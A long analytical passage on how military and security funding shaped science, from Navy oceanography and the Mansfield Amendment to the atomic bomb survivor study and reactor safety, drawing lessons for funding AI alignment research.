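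Henry Stommel and Arnold Arons developed a model of deep ocean circulation that could explain the thermocline. In the model, differences in density and the Earth's rotation drive deep currents that carry cold water towards warm regions, which maintains the thermocline. In their 2023 review of *Science on a Mission*, Watkins and Ohnesorge stress that the Navy did more than pay for this research. Its practical need to solve problems with sonar led scientists to a fundamental question about a part of the ocean that, in Oreskes's words, "just about everyone else had ignored".

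The same interest in sound left the effects of underwater noise on animals almost unstudied. Oreskes calls this subject "a domain of ignorance". The Navy had little use for marine biology, and research on the subject might have revealed harm from its own equipment.

Oceanographers discovered a drawback of Navy funding when it declined and they looked for work on climate change. They proposed to measure the ocean's temperature by sending loud pulses of sound across it and timing their arrival, since the speed of sound in water depends on temperature. Marine biologists and members of the public feared the noise would harm whales and other mammals. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, the opposition surprised the oceanographers, and they could not produce credible evidence in their defence. They had to study the effects on marine mammals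 before going ahead.

Melbourne Briscoe, an oceanographer who had worked at ONR, rejected Oreskes's argument in a 2021 review for the journal *Oceanography*. Briscoe accused Oreskes of choosing cases to fit a thesis and of treating research as either basic or useful when it can be both. Briscoe wrote that ONR managers had orders to find the best scientists and let them do what they wanted. In the early 1970s, Briscoe and colleagues at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution won ONR grants and later came across a document describing the "military relevance" of their work. ONR staff had made up that description afterwards to satisfy the rules.

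Briscoe replied that ONR did fund several studies of how sound affects marine mammals, and reported personally approving the money without directing the results. This shows that the neglect was not permanent, but it doesn't explain why the climate researchers were so poorly prepared.

Both sides rely on testimony from people with something at stake. Paul Fye, the director of Woods Hole, wrote in 1959 that reliance on military projects had "invariably influenced to some degree the direction of the research itself". Oreskes treats this as an admission, but Briscoe points out that Fye was writing to ask the National Science Foundation for money. Briscoe was himself defending a former employer. Watkins and Ohnesorge add that dependence on one sponsor can change how scientists remember their motives, leading them to sincerely overstate their freedom. That may be true, but it makes Oreskes's thesis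 hard to refute if every denial can be treated as evidence of military influence.

The topics scientists left unstudied are better evidence about the influence of military funding than what scientists said about their freedom. In 1965 Frederick Aldrich proposed using Alvin, a Navy-funded research submarine, to look for giant squid. The Navy had other priorities, and nobody photographed a live giant squid underwater until 2004. Briscoe answers that no sponsor can pay for everything, and that the Navy sensibly concentrated on broad areas such as physical oceanography and geophysics. This concedes more to Oreskes than Briscoe seems to intend, because scientists could be entirely free within physical oceanography while marine biology went unfunded.

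### Secrecy and the sea floor

Navy surveys revealed underwater mountains, ridges and trenches in detail, which helped scientists develop plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer layer consists of moving plates. But the Navy classified much of the depth data, and Oreskes argues that this delayed the theory, according to Live Science's *US Navy's Secrecy Likely Stalled Ocean Science Progress for Decades*. Harry Hess, a geologist who had served in the Navy, proposed in the 1960s that new sea floor forms along ocean ridges. Oreskes found this work nearly identical to what he had been doing in 1938, and suggested that secrecy had kept new data from him and others in the meantime.

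Scientists found partial ways around the rules. Some published deliberately coarse maps that showed the overall shape of the sea floor but hid the exact measurements. Colleagues without a security clearance could then see the large features, but not finer detail that might have mattered.

In a reply on a personal website to a 2025 lecture by Oreskes, John Milsom calls secrecy a "totally inadequate" explanation for the delay. The strongest evidence for plate tectonics included magnetic stripes on the sea floor, and nobody had the instruments to detect them before the Second World War. Many geologists were also hostile to the idea that continents move. Milsom adds that a seismograph network that governments built in the 1960s, largely to monitor nuclear tests, helped convince them. Security funding may therefore have advanced the theory by paying for instruments, even if the secrecy around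 maps held it back. The harm from secrecy is well documented, but it is much harder to establish that secrecy delayed the theory by three decades.

Briscoe argues that Oreskes confuses classification with directed funding. The distinction matters because a sponsor can let scientists choose their questions and still prevent them from sharing the answers. For long-run research, such secrecy can be nearly as damaging as directing the questions, because the person who could use a result may be in another field or country.

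### Which questions gained and which lost

Research benefited most when it concerned the physical environment where the sponsor had to operate, such as how sound moves through seawater. Expensive research also benefited if success would look like a national victory, as in particle physics. Sometimes the hope of building a weapon led to a new field. According to Physics Today's *Cold War science*, the historian Benjamin Wilson traced nonlinear optics, the study of how very intense light interacts with matter, to the prospect of shooting down missiles with lasers.

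Questions without a link to a mission or a rival fared worse, and even within a defence budget, spending on basic research could fall while spending on applied work rose. Preliminary figures in Physics Today's *Government-Sponsored Research* show this happening during the Korean War, between the 1951 and 1952 fiscal years. Across all sciences at universities and other nonprofit institutions, the Defense Department's spending on basic research fell from $43.9 million to $34.3 million, while its spending on applied research rose from $94.5 million to $119.5 million.

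Research on the harm that a sponsor's own technology does to others was especially vulnerable. The Navy could ignore the effects of sonar on whales for years without its sonar working any worse. A misaligned weapon would endanger the people using it, so a defence ministry has a better reason to study alignment than the Navy had to study whales. It has less reason to study how AI systems that do what their operators want could harm other people.

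## What happens to research when the threat grows or fades?

Money for American research rose quickly after security scares, but it could fall again while the threat remained. Physicists suffered their worst slump around 1970, during both the Cold War and the Vietnam War. When the Cold War ended, the best-known project lost was a particle accelerator. Its supporters could no longer cite rivalry with the Soviet Union to defend it when it ran into ordinary problems such as rising costs.

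### Sputnik and the training bubble

The federal government spent $3.9 billion on research and development in the 1957 fiscal year, about 5% of its budget. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October. By 1967 the spending had quadrupled to about $16.5 billion, or 11% of the budget, including more than $2 billion for basic research, according to Kevles's *The Crisis of Contemporary Science* (1995). Although the alarm was about Soviet rockets, civilian research gained more over the decade than defence research did. Spending on space and medicine grew so fast that the defence share of the total fell from three-quarters to slightly less than half.

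The surge also changed how many people went into physics. *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (Kaiser, 2012) likens the training of physicists in these years to a speculative bubble, in which enthusiasm pushes a price far above any careful estimate of value. In the 1950s Nicholas DeWitt and Alexander Korol, working at two research centres that the CIA secretly funded, studied Soviet technical education. The enthusiasm began with a statistic from DeWitt's tables, which seemed to show the Soviet Union producing two to three times as many science and engineering graduates a year as the United States.

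Both researchers warned against such comparisons, partly because many Soviet students took correspondence courses with no laboratory work. Newspapers and defence officials repeated the ratio without the warnings. After Sputnik, leading physicists repeated it too, including Hans Bethe, who used it in radio talks without knowing where it came from.

The ratio held only for engineering, agriculture and health combined. For engineering, science and mathematics combined, the Soviet lead was a tenth as large. In physics alone, the United States was producing twice as many graduates as the Soviet Union. Anyone could have checked these figures in DeWitt's published tables.

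Congress responded with the education act of 1958, which paid for about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year. American universities had been awarding only about 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences. By 1970, 148 universities were awarding physics doctorates, up from 78 ten years earlier. Hecht's *Postwar Employment Bubble Bursts* reports that the yearly number of new physics doctorates rose from about 500 to about 1,600 over the same decade. Forecasters expected all of them to find work in the profession. In 1964 the American Institute of Physics projected a shortage of 20,000 physicists by 1970.

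Britain had a similar system of doctorates, so it gives a rough idea of what might have happened without the alarm. In the decade after Sputnik, British physics doctorates grew at the same rate as doctorates there overall. The Soviet Union, the other country in the race, most closely matched the American pattern.

The predicted shortage turned out to be a shortage of jobs. Kaiser gives the numbers of job seekers and jobs registered with the American Institute of Physics:

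| Year | Job seekers | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 449 | 514 |
| 1968 | 989 | 253 |
| 1970 | 1,010 | 63 |
| 1971 | 1,053 | 53 |

New physics doctorates peaked in 1971 and had fallen by 47% by 1980, while doctorates across all fields fell by 8% over the same period. By the mid-1970s, federal research and development spending, adjusted for inflation, was 20% below its 1967 level.

A fading threat explains only part of this. Kaiser mentions détente, the easing of relations with the Soviet Union in the early 1970s, but job seekers already outnumbered jobs by nearly four to one in 1968. By then Pentagon auditors had begun questioning whether basic research at universities was worth its cost. Students were protesting against military work on campus, and the armed forces had started to withdraw the draft deferments that let science students stay in school. Hecht adds that budget watchers doubted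 the country could keep increasing spending on basic research while fighting a war. The Vietnam War was also a security concern, but it competed with long-run research for money.

A research field can slump even while its budget grows. In Physics Today's *Prospects for physics support continue to deteriorate* (1971), H. William Koch, the director of the American Institute of Physics, explained that the United States had added 1,300 new doctorates in 1970 to a physics profession of 14,300. Funds had to grow by 8 to 9% a year after inflation to pay the newcomers' salaries. If funds grew by only 4%, about half of the newcomers would not find jobs. A field that recruits quickly in response to a threat therefore needs its budget to keep growing after concern about the threat fades.

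Many of the people who left physics stayed in technical work, some in lasers and fibre optics and others in the computer industry. Physics kept growing, but far more slowly. The number of papers listed each year in *Physics Abstracts* rose by about 3% a year from 1971 to 1999, compared with 12% before.

The cycle then repeated. In the 1980s President Reagan raised defence spending, and Americans worried about economic competition from Japan. The National Science Foundation (NSF) predicted a shortage of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010, using a study that estimated supply but ignored demand. The Cold War then ended, and by 2002 the yearly number of physics doctorates had fallen 26% from its 1990s peak, compared with just over 6% for all fields.

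### The Mansfield Amendment

The slump around 1970 coincided with an attempt to separate basic research from military funding. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, added a section to the law authorising defence purchases for the 1970 fiscal year. The section barred the Defense Department from funding any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

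Mansfield thought universities relied too much on the armed forces. By his figures, the Defense Department planned to spend $311 million on academic research that year, more than the NSF's $277 million. He wanted military spending to fall to a quarter of the NSF's, according to Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research* (1970). He said it would not be "a national calamity" if civilian agencies did not make up the difference.

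His aide Charles Ferris later described the amendment as a protest against security-justified funding itself. In Physics Today's *Paxton to head new NSF Division of Materials Research* (1971), Ferris said Congress should support basic research for its own sake, and not only "under a veil of national security". He also thought scientists had damaged their reputation by taking defence money while claiming their work had nothing to do with defence.

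John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, disputed Mansfield's figures, saying they included a lot of applied work. He also argued that the Pentagon needed direct contact with scientists, and that if the NSF paid for the research instead, it would be a middleman that did not understand the military's problems.

The Pentagon ordered a review of its projects but set no criteria. Donald MacArthur, one of Foster's deputies, found it very difficult to connect a project to a specific military function in one step, but said he could do it in three. Most alignment theory would need at least three steps to connect to a military function.

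*Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that reviewers had applied the rule very differently. Army headquarters reinstated 14 of 28 projects that its field offices had rejected. The Navy's first reviewers rejected five of 200 general physics projects, but its final reviewers rejected 47. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) interpreted the rule broadly and dropped nothing.

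The armed services disqualified 434 of about 6,600 basic research projects. Of these, 220 were using fiscal 1970 money, and their $8.8 million was about 2% of the research funds available that year. GAO pointed out that the total investment was much larger because most projects ran for several years. The 72 projects the Air Force disqualified had cost $3.9 million that year and nearly $19 million in earlier years.

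The Army ended a 15-year project in mathematical theory, and the list of disqualified work also included algebraic topology. The Navy gave up a 14-year project on preventing tooth decay because most sailors did not serve for long. The Air Force even disqualified safety research on collisions between birds and aircraft.

The amendment did less damage than the budget cuts that came with it. President Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, estimated that the Pentagon's spending on university research had fallen by about $20 million, perhaps $5 million of it because of the amendment. He said in Physics Today's *DuBridge, McElroy, Daddario Comment on Budget Prospects* (1970) that over 90% of existing projects met the new test. But officials used the test more widely than they had to. The Pentagon applied it to money left over from earlier years, which the law did not cover, according to Physics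 Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970). Ferris complained that other agencies were using "relevance" to choose their own cuts and blaming Mansfield.

### What the National Science Foundation took over

By early 1971, federal agencies other than the NSF were dropping projects worth $80 million to $90 million for all these reasons. The NSF's proposed budget for fiscal 1972 included $40 million in response, plus $12.8 million for a group of ARPA laboratories and $1.8 million for a magnet laboratory the Air Force was abandoning, according to Physics Today's *Budget outlook bright or dim, depending on your viewpoint* (1971). Even if Congress granted all of it, about a third of the dropped work would still lack a sponsor.

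Scientists who had lost military grants could not simply transfer them to the NSF. Its director, William McElroy, said they would have to compete with everyone else. Mansfield's office had intended this, since it wanted civilian agencies to judge the work afresh. At first there was little new money to compete for. The NSF's grants for physics projects fell from $30.4 million in 1969 to $28.2 million in 1970 and recovered to $31.1 million in 1971, according to NSF's *Annual Report 1971* (1972). McElroy acknowledged in the report that part of the 1971 increase in research grants replaced support that other agencies had withdrawn.

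The clearest success was in materials science. ARPA began setting up interdisciplinary materials laboratories at universities in 1960, starting with Cornell, Pennsylvania and Northwestern, and eventually supported twelve. The NSF took over the programme in 1972 and renamed it, according to DARPA's *Materials Science*. An ARPA spokesman told Physics Today that the agency liked to get research started and then withdraw, and that officials had discussed a transfer five or six years earlier. The transfer also suited the NSF, which had a small staff and, according to one of its assistant directors, found large blocks of research easier to handle.

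Young theoretical physicists had a harder time. Physics Today described theoretical physics as probably the worst-hit part of the field, and noted that reviewers often emphasised an applicant's past reputation. The NSF asked for $5.6 million for theory instead of $3.8 million, partly to help these newcomers. The contrast suggests that replacing a sponsor is easiest for an organised programme whose sponsor has planned its departure. People with individual grants and little reputation are much more vulnerable, and many researchers in a new theoretical field would be in that position.

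Congress softened the rule after a year. The version for fiscal 1971 required only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation", and left the Secretary of Defense to decide whether one existed. Mansfield said this was worse than having no rule, because Congress had handed the decision to the department it was trying to restrain. The House then passed a bill for fiscal 1972 with no such restriction.

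Pentagon officials remained cautious anyway. Kevles writes that the department took the amendment "lastingly to heart". What officials consider relevant may matter more for long-run research than the wording of the law. The episode also counts against Anton Leicht's claim that securitization is irreversible, since civilians took over some military research while the Cold War continued.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

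The Superconducting Super Collider was to be the world's most powerful particle accelerator, an underground ring in Texas about 52 miles around. Each of its two beams would have had 20 times the energy of those at Fermilab, which had the leading American accelerator. President Reagan backed the project in 1987, and in 1989 Congress voted to build it for $5.9 billion.

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. In June 1992 the House of Representatives voted by a margin of 51 to cancel the collider. The Senate and President Bush rescued it, but the House tried again and succeeded in October 1993. Senator Dave Durenberger, a Republican from Minnesota, said he would have kept funding the project if the country were competing with a superpower like the Soviet Union and the collider would improve national security, but "we face no such threat."

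Like the Stanford accelerator, the collider would not have helped to build a weapon. Kevles explains that during the Cold War, supporters valued such machines for prestige and as insurance that any unexpected discovery with military uses would reach the United States first. Both arguments depended on having a rival, and by 1993 nobody could invoke the Soviet Union as Stanford's supporters had.

The project also had serious problems of its own. Its estimated cost rose to more than $8 billion in 1991 and to about $11 billion by 1993. GAO reported in early 1993 that the project was over budget and behind schedule, and that its managers still lacked a fully working system for tracking cost and schedule. *Tunnel Visions* (2015), a history of the project by Michael Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb, describes clashes among the physicists, engineers from the defence industry and the Energy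 Department officials who oversaw them. Foreign governments had not provided the large contributions the project's backers had hoped for. The US government had spent about $2 billion by the time the project ended.

These causes are hard to separate because the rival disappeared while costs were rising. But the Soviet Union was already gone in 1992, when the Senate saved the collider, so its absence cannot explain why the rescue failed a year later. The higher cost estimates, reports of bad management and growing concern about the federal deficit explain that better. Durenberger was also only one senator, and it was the House that killed the project.

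High costs alone don't explain the collider's cancellation, since the space station cost more than twice as much and survived. According to Kevles, the station had $8 billion in foreign commitments and the support of the aerospace industry, and it reportedly provided 75,000 jobs. Most of the collider's contracts went to only five states, and Texas received about four times as much as the next one, California. Physicists from other fields, who were competing for the same federal money, also helped to end the collider.

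Most plausibly, the end of the Cold War made the collider vulnerable, and its costs, management and narrow political support then led to its cancellation. A security justification had helped protect it in bad years. A programme that has relied on that justification may have little else to protect it once the rival is gone.

Federal support for science as a whole did not collapse. The government still provided about $70 billion for research and development in fiscal 1995, including 60% of the money universities spent on research.

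### Biodefence after 2001

In biology, the sharpest complaint came while funding was still rising. Soon after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators, and five people died. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American sponsor of medical research, increased its biodefence spending from roughly $50 million a year before the attacks to more than $1.5 billion in 2003.

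In March 2005 more than 700 microbiologists objected in an open letter to the NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, which the journal *Science* published. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, organised it. The signatories argued that the NIH was diverting research from subjects that mattered greatly for public health to ones that mattered mainly for biodefence. They compared the grants made in 1996–2000 with those made from 2001 to January 2005:

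| Subject of the grants | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six diseases with potential as weapons, including anthrax and plague | 33 | 497 | About 15 times as many |
| Model microbes that biologists use to study basic processes | 490 | 289 | Down 41% |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | Down 27% |

Zerhouni and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's infectious disease institute, replied that the premise was wrong. They said Congress and the president had added the biodefence money to the existing budget and would not otherwise have given it to microbiology. They also expected research on dangerous microbes to help with natural infections.

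The counts somewhat exaggerate the decline, because the second period was almost a year shorter than the first. Even at an unchanged yearly rate, the number of grants would have dropped by nearly a fifth. The shorter period could explain much of the fall in grants for other disease-causing microbes, but less than half of the fall in grants for model microbes. The signatories were also not neutral, since many worked in the fields that were losing grants.

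The NIH's reply does not settle the matter, because even if every dollar was additional, the supply of microbiologists and laboratories did not grow with the money. When a researcher switches from a harmless soil bacterium to anthrax because the money is there, one fewer person studies the soil bacterium. If enough researchers switch, applications for the older kind of work will fall, and so will grants, even if no official cuts its budget. The counts cannot show how much of the decline happened this way, but they do show why a larger total budget is weak evidence that basic research is safe.

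### The CHIPS and Science Act

Biodefence researchers at least received the money politicians promised. Research funding justified by economic and technological competition has a worse record. Congress can pass a law authorising spending, but an agency has no money to spend until Congress passes another law appropriating it.

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, largely a response to competition with China, appropriated about $52.7 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research. It also authorised $81 billion over five years for the NSF, according to Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, but left that money to be appropriated later. Of the $81 billion, $20 billion was for a new directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships, and $61 billion was for the rest of the foundation's work.

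Funding soon fell far short of what was promised. The act authorised about $17.8 billion for the NSF in fiscal 2026, but Congress appropriated $8.75 billion, slightly less than half.

The new directorate then grew at the expense of the old ones. The NSF's main research account was about $7.2 billion in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026. Widder calculates that, within that account, funding for the technology directorate rose by 46%, from $618 million to $901 million, while the six older research directorates lost $860 million, or 16%. Funding for biology fell by 27% and for the social sciences by 40%. Congress had said that no directorate should fall more than 5% below its 2024 level, but all six older ones did.

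The technology directorate gained only about a third of what the others lost. Much of the rest went to cross-cutting programmes, administration and polar research, so competition with China cannot explain the whole shift. But supporters of the act had expected the new directorate to come with extra money. That money did not arrive, so the NSF had to pay for the new mission from a flat budget.

The pattern is older than the 2022 act. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026), Widder, who has spent a career advocating for the agency, traces it to the American Competitiveness Initiative of 2006. Successive authorisation laws gave the NSF new duties without matching funding. Widder also credits the appropriations committees with defending the agency when the White House did not.

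Defence research has also faced this kind of uncertainty. President Trump's budget proposal for fiscal 2026 would have cut research and development at four of the five main research agencies and raised it by 23% at the Defense Department. But that increase depended on $37.1 billion from a separate law. Without that money, defence research would have fallen by 18%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*.

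The act authorises about $18.9 billion for the NSF in fiscal 2027, the last year it covers. The president asked for about $4 billion. FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) reports that a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion in April 2026. Congress had not agreed on a figure by early December, and a temporary funding law expires on 11 December. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes the funding levels as still unsettled. The House subcommittee also proposed $7 billion the year before, and the NSF ended up with $8.75 billion. The same amount this year would be less than half of what the act authorised.

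## Did security agencies sustain safety research on earlier technologies?

Some of the scientists the military funded after 1945 were trying to make a technology safer, though most were not. American security agencies paid for research on how to detect secret nuclear tests, how radiation affects people, how reactors fail and how to prove that a computer program does what its designers intend. This work resembles AI safety research more than particle physics does, because the sponsors were building or relying on the dangerous technology. One of the four programmes is still running after almost eighty years. The other three fared worse, and the tests of duration, direction, openness, people and succession help to separate the reasons.

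### Listening for nuclear tests

In the late 1950s, American and Soviet diplomats were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. The ban would be of little use unless each side could detect cheating, and an underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. Only a few dozen institutions practised seismology at the time, mostly with paper records that outsiders rarely saw. In a 1998 Physics Today article, the historian Kai-Henrik Barth described how scientists from the two countries disagreed along national lines about what the instruments could do, which theories were valid and how to interpret the data.

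In September 1959 the Defense Department started the Vela research programme and gave it to ARPA, now DARPA. Vela Uniform, the part that dealt with underground explosions, aimed to detect smaller explosions and distinguish them from earthquakes. Spending on seismology had reached $202 million by 1970, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997).

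Much of this money bought instruments. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey set up a worldwide network of standard seismographs, which had about 115 stations across most of the non-communist world at its peak in the early 1970s, according to *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network*. Its designers tuned the instruments to pick up surface waves from very small events, which helped distinguish explosions from earthquakes. The stations also recorded natural earthquakes, and seismologists could use the records to work out where earthquakes happen and which way the rock slips. John Milsom writes that this evidence helped convince geologists that continents move.

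ARPA's funding for seismic research fluctuated more than the need for it. The budget fell from $31 million in 1970 to $9 million in 1975, not adjusted for inflation, although both superpowers were still testing weapons. It was back up to $18 million by 1982. Universities avoided the worst of the cuts, receiving about $6 million a year until 1983.

Budgets later rose, but ARPA spent a growing share on new seismograph arrays and computer centres, and university involvement shrank. In 1990 Congress moved money from ARPA to a new Air Force programme for university research. That programme issued 57 grants or contracts before it ended in 1996, but its budget was in difficulty every year and many leading seismologists chose not to take part.

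In September 1996 governments began signing a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, which monitoring research was meant to make possible. Universities and some contractors had been getting about $12 million a year for basic and applied work on monitoring. For fiscal 1997 the Defense Department planned to spend $8.8 million on outside research, and the Energy Department was cutting its own outside grants. The Energy Department had $69.6 million for monitoring research that year, but spread it across four national laboratories, and $45.1 million was for satellites. The National Research Council called the result a major decrease in support for basic research. A treaty creates an urgent need for working monitoring systems, and building them can take money that used to pay for new ideas. A law that suddenly required a government institute to test every new AI model could have the same effect.

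The US Geological Survey, a civilian agency, took over the seismograph network, and a National Academies panel drew up a prioritized budget for operating and improving it. In the mid-1980s the Survey worked with a consortium of American universities and Project IDA, another seismic network, to establish a successor with 150 stations. UC San Diego's *Long-running Seismic Network Awarded $16.7 Million Extension* reports that the National Science Foundation later awarded the consortium $93 million to maintain the successor network. Earthquake researchers need much the same records as people who detect bomb tests, so a civilian agency had its own reasons to pay.

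A sponsor may also resist the findings of research it funds. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, argued in the 1980s that seismographs could detect Soviet tests well enough. In Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, he recalled meeting resistance from "exceedingly conservative people", particularly at DARPA. The agency had funded detection research, but a finding that detection worked would strengthen the case for a treaty that also limited American weapons. An AI agency might similarly fund tests of dangerous models but dislike results that favour restraint.

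### Following the atomic bomb survivors

In November 1946 President Truman approved a directive for the National Academy of Sciences to study the long-term effects of the atomic bomb on people. The academy created the Atomic Bomb Casualty Commission, which opened in Hiroshima in 1947 and in Nagasaki in 1948. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that built America's nuclear weapons, paid for it. *Reflections on the Work of the Atomic Bomb Casualty Commission in Japan* (Beebe, 1979) reports that the planners expected the findings to be useful in industry and medicine as well as in war, so security was only part of the justification.

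The Atomic Bomb Casualty Commission's study nearly failed. By 1950 the commission employed more than 1,000 people, but it had no research strategy apart from an excellent genetics project. Doctors examined whoever came, found little new, and saw fewer people each year. Money ran short as the Korean War continued and prices rose in Japan. According to *The Atomic Bomb Casualty Commission in Retrospect* (1998), the commission came closest to closing in 1953, while Beebe mentions talk of closure in late 1954.

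In 1955, a visiting committee under the epidemiologist Thomas Francis rescued the study of atomic bomb survivors. Its main proposal was that researchers choose a fixed sample, including survivors at various distances from the explosions and similar people who had not been exposed, and follow everyone in it until death. This would let them compare death rates between people who had received different doses of radiation. Researchers who count only the patients who come to a clinic can't calculate how often a disease occurs, because they don't know how many healthy people stayed at home.

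The resulting Life Span Study has 120,321 members. Japanese authorities gave the researchers access to family registers, which record deaths, and the researchers have lost track of only 0.07% of the members, according to *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation* (Kamiya, Sakata and Rajaraman, 2025).

The researchers also needed to know how much radiation each person had received. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, part of the American nuclear complex, led this work. Scientists measured radiation from nuclear explosions at the Nevada test site and tested how well Japanese-style wooden houses blocked it. Interviewers asked survivors where they had been, which floor they were on and whether they were sitting or standing. Few sponsors other than a weapons agency could have arranged the explosions, so supporters of security funding can cite this as a case where access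 to weapons tests mattered.

Leukaemia appeared about two years after the bombings and peaked after six to eight years. Deaths from other cancers rose above the normal rate only after about ten years. The researchers have found no inherited harm in survivors' children so far. Beebe reports an estimate that radiation caused about 415 cancer deaths among Japan's 285,000 registered survivors between 1950 and 1974. About 70,000 of them died of other causes in the same period. A short or small study could easily have missed most of that effect of radiation.

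Several arrangements kept the work going:

- The fixed list gave every new director the same job. A successor could improve the examinations, but could not start again without wasting the records already collected.
- From about 1960 the commission wrote down its research plans in English and Japanese. Most American staff left after two years, and the written plans kept the methods consistent.
- The academy stood between the researchers and the agency that paid them.
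- Since 1975 Japan and the United States have shared control and costs equally.

Another funding crisis led the US and Japanese governments to replace the commission with a Japanese foundation, the Radiation Effects Research Foundation, which kept the same programme. The commission's yearly cost had risen from $1.9 million in 1959 to $6.2 million in fiscal 1974, as Japanese prices climbed and the dollar fell, even though its staff had shrunk. The US National Cancer Institute had to provide emergency money. The commission's director had asked for a stronger Japanese commitment in the late 1960s, but the two governments began talks only in 1973, when closure was a real threat. The US Energy Department inherited the AEC's role and still pays the American share.

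Beebe also credits the good sense of a few individuals, the historic importance of the subject and some early discoveries. Some of this was luck, so another sponsor that copied the contract and written plans might not get the same result.

The study's origins did lasting damage to its relations with the people it studied. American researchers arrived under a military occupation, examined people whom their own country had bombed, and generally did not treat them. The historian Susan Lindee, in *Suffering Made Real*, asks why the commission had a "no-treatment" policy that conflicted with what its staff did. Beebe, who had worked on the research, defends the policy. Survivors received written reports of their examinations, doctors referred them for care, and the Hiroshima clinic kept a ward of 12 to 15 beds where some were treated. General medical care would have cost far more. Beebe concedes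 that offering it would have made the study more acceptable to the community.

The mistrust also reduced the data the researchers could collect. Newspapers called the survivors guinea pigs and drew the commission's pathologists as vultures. In 1963 the researchers obtained autopsies for 44% of the study members who died, but by the late 1970s the rate had fallen below 20%, and they stopped asking. Attendance at the regular medical examinations held up much better. Criticism continued after 1975. In the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *70 Years of the Radiation Effects Research Foundation, Part 1*, one man who accepted the importance of the research said he felt torn, and hoped the foundation would keep asking whether its studies were on the survivors' side.

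At the end of 2020, 21% of the Life Span Study's members were still alive, with an average age of 83. Two-thirds of those still alive had been ten or younger when the atomic bombs fell. Children appear to be especially sensitive to radiation, so some of the study's most valuable results may still be to come. Governments and international bodies base radiation limits partly on its findings, but even a long-running study can't guarantee that politicians will heed its results. Von Hippel (2026) warns in *The Trump administration's reckless attack on radiation protection will have long-term consequences* that the administration's dislike of regulation has given new visibility to a fringe theory that low doses of radiation are good for people.

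### Reactor safety and the breeder

The AEC also promoted nuclear power, and from the mid-1960s it spent about as much on peaceful uses as on weapons. Its reactor safety research was therefore only partly justified by security. The case is still relevant because the AEC began as a security agency and was responsible for both developing a technology and finding out whether it was safe.

A reactor's fuel stays hot after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that an accident in which this system and the containment building both failed could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. After polling experts, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year. It also admitted that nobody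 knew, or would ever know, the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

Commercial competition made the question more urgent. Two manufacturers sold reactors at a loss to win customers and offered much larger plants than anyone had operated. Engineers worried that containment might not hold if the fuel in such a plant melted, so safety came to depend more on emergency cooling. According to a history from Idaho National Laboratory, engineers from Phillips, which ran the AEC's reactor testing station in Idaho, began a $19.4 million programme in 1963 to build a reactor for studying loss of coolant.

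The AEC's reactor development division, under Milton Shaw, controlled this research and was also developing the breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. A series of articles in *Science* alleged that the division had quietly moved money from safety research on ordinary water-cooled reactors to speed up the breeder. The articles also alleged that it forbade its safety researchers to talk directly to the AEC's regulators, who needed their results to decide which plants to license.

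These problems became public when the AEC held hearings on emergency cooling from January 1972 to July 1973, with about six months of sessions. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* quotes testimony by Daniel Ford, a critic of the AEC, that he had visited Oak Ridge and the Idaho station and had been surprised to find the researchers' views so close to his own. Many of the researchers openly disagreed with the AEC's official position once the hearings were under way.

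The AEC had funded competent safety research, and its own experts had serious doubts about the cooling systems, but their findings did not get through to the people who made decisions. Counting grants or staff would not have revealed this. A company or ministry that develops AI could have the same problem if its alignment researchers reported only to the managers responsible for launching the next model.

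The AEC tightened its rules for emergency cooling in December 1973. Its new chair, the marine biologist Dixy Lee Ray, had already moved safety research on water-cooled reactors out of Shaw's division. In 1974 Congress replaced the AEC with two agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would license reactors and have its own research office, and the other agency would develop energy technology and build weapons. This gave safety research a sponsor that was not also trying to develop a reactor. The change happened because outsiders forced a public argument, and because many people had come to object to an agency that regulated the industry it was promoting.

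### Proving programs correct

Of the four cases, computer security is probably the most like alignment. Its researchers wanted to know what a complicated program would do in every situation, including ones nobody had tested.

Computer security became a problem in the 1960s, when several people began to share one computer at the same time. Universities could accept the risk that one user might read another's files, but the armed forces had secrets to protect. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports that official "tiger teams" succeeded whenever they tried to break into existing systems. Even if a team had failed, the test could not have established that the system was secure, because the team might not have thought of the right attack.

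In 1972 an Air Force panel estimated that the service was losing $100 million a year because no computer could safely hold files that some of its users were not allowed to see. The panel proposed an $8 million research programme. Designers would put everything that mattered for security into a small core program called a kernel, and mathematicians would then prove that the kernel obeyed a precise definition of security.

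David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working with Air Force money, supplied the definition. It has two main rules:

- Nobody may read a file classified above their own clearance.
- A program that can read a secret file may not write to a less secret one, because a malicious program could otherwise copy secrets to a place where anyone could read them.

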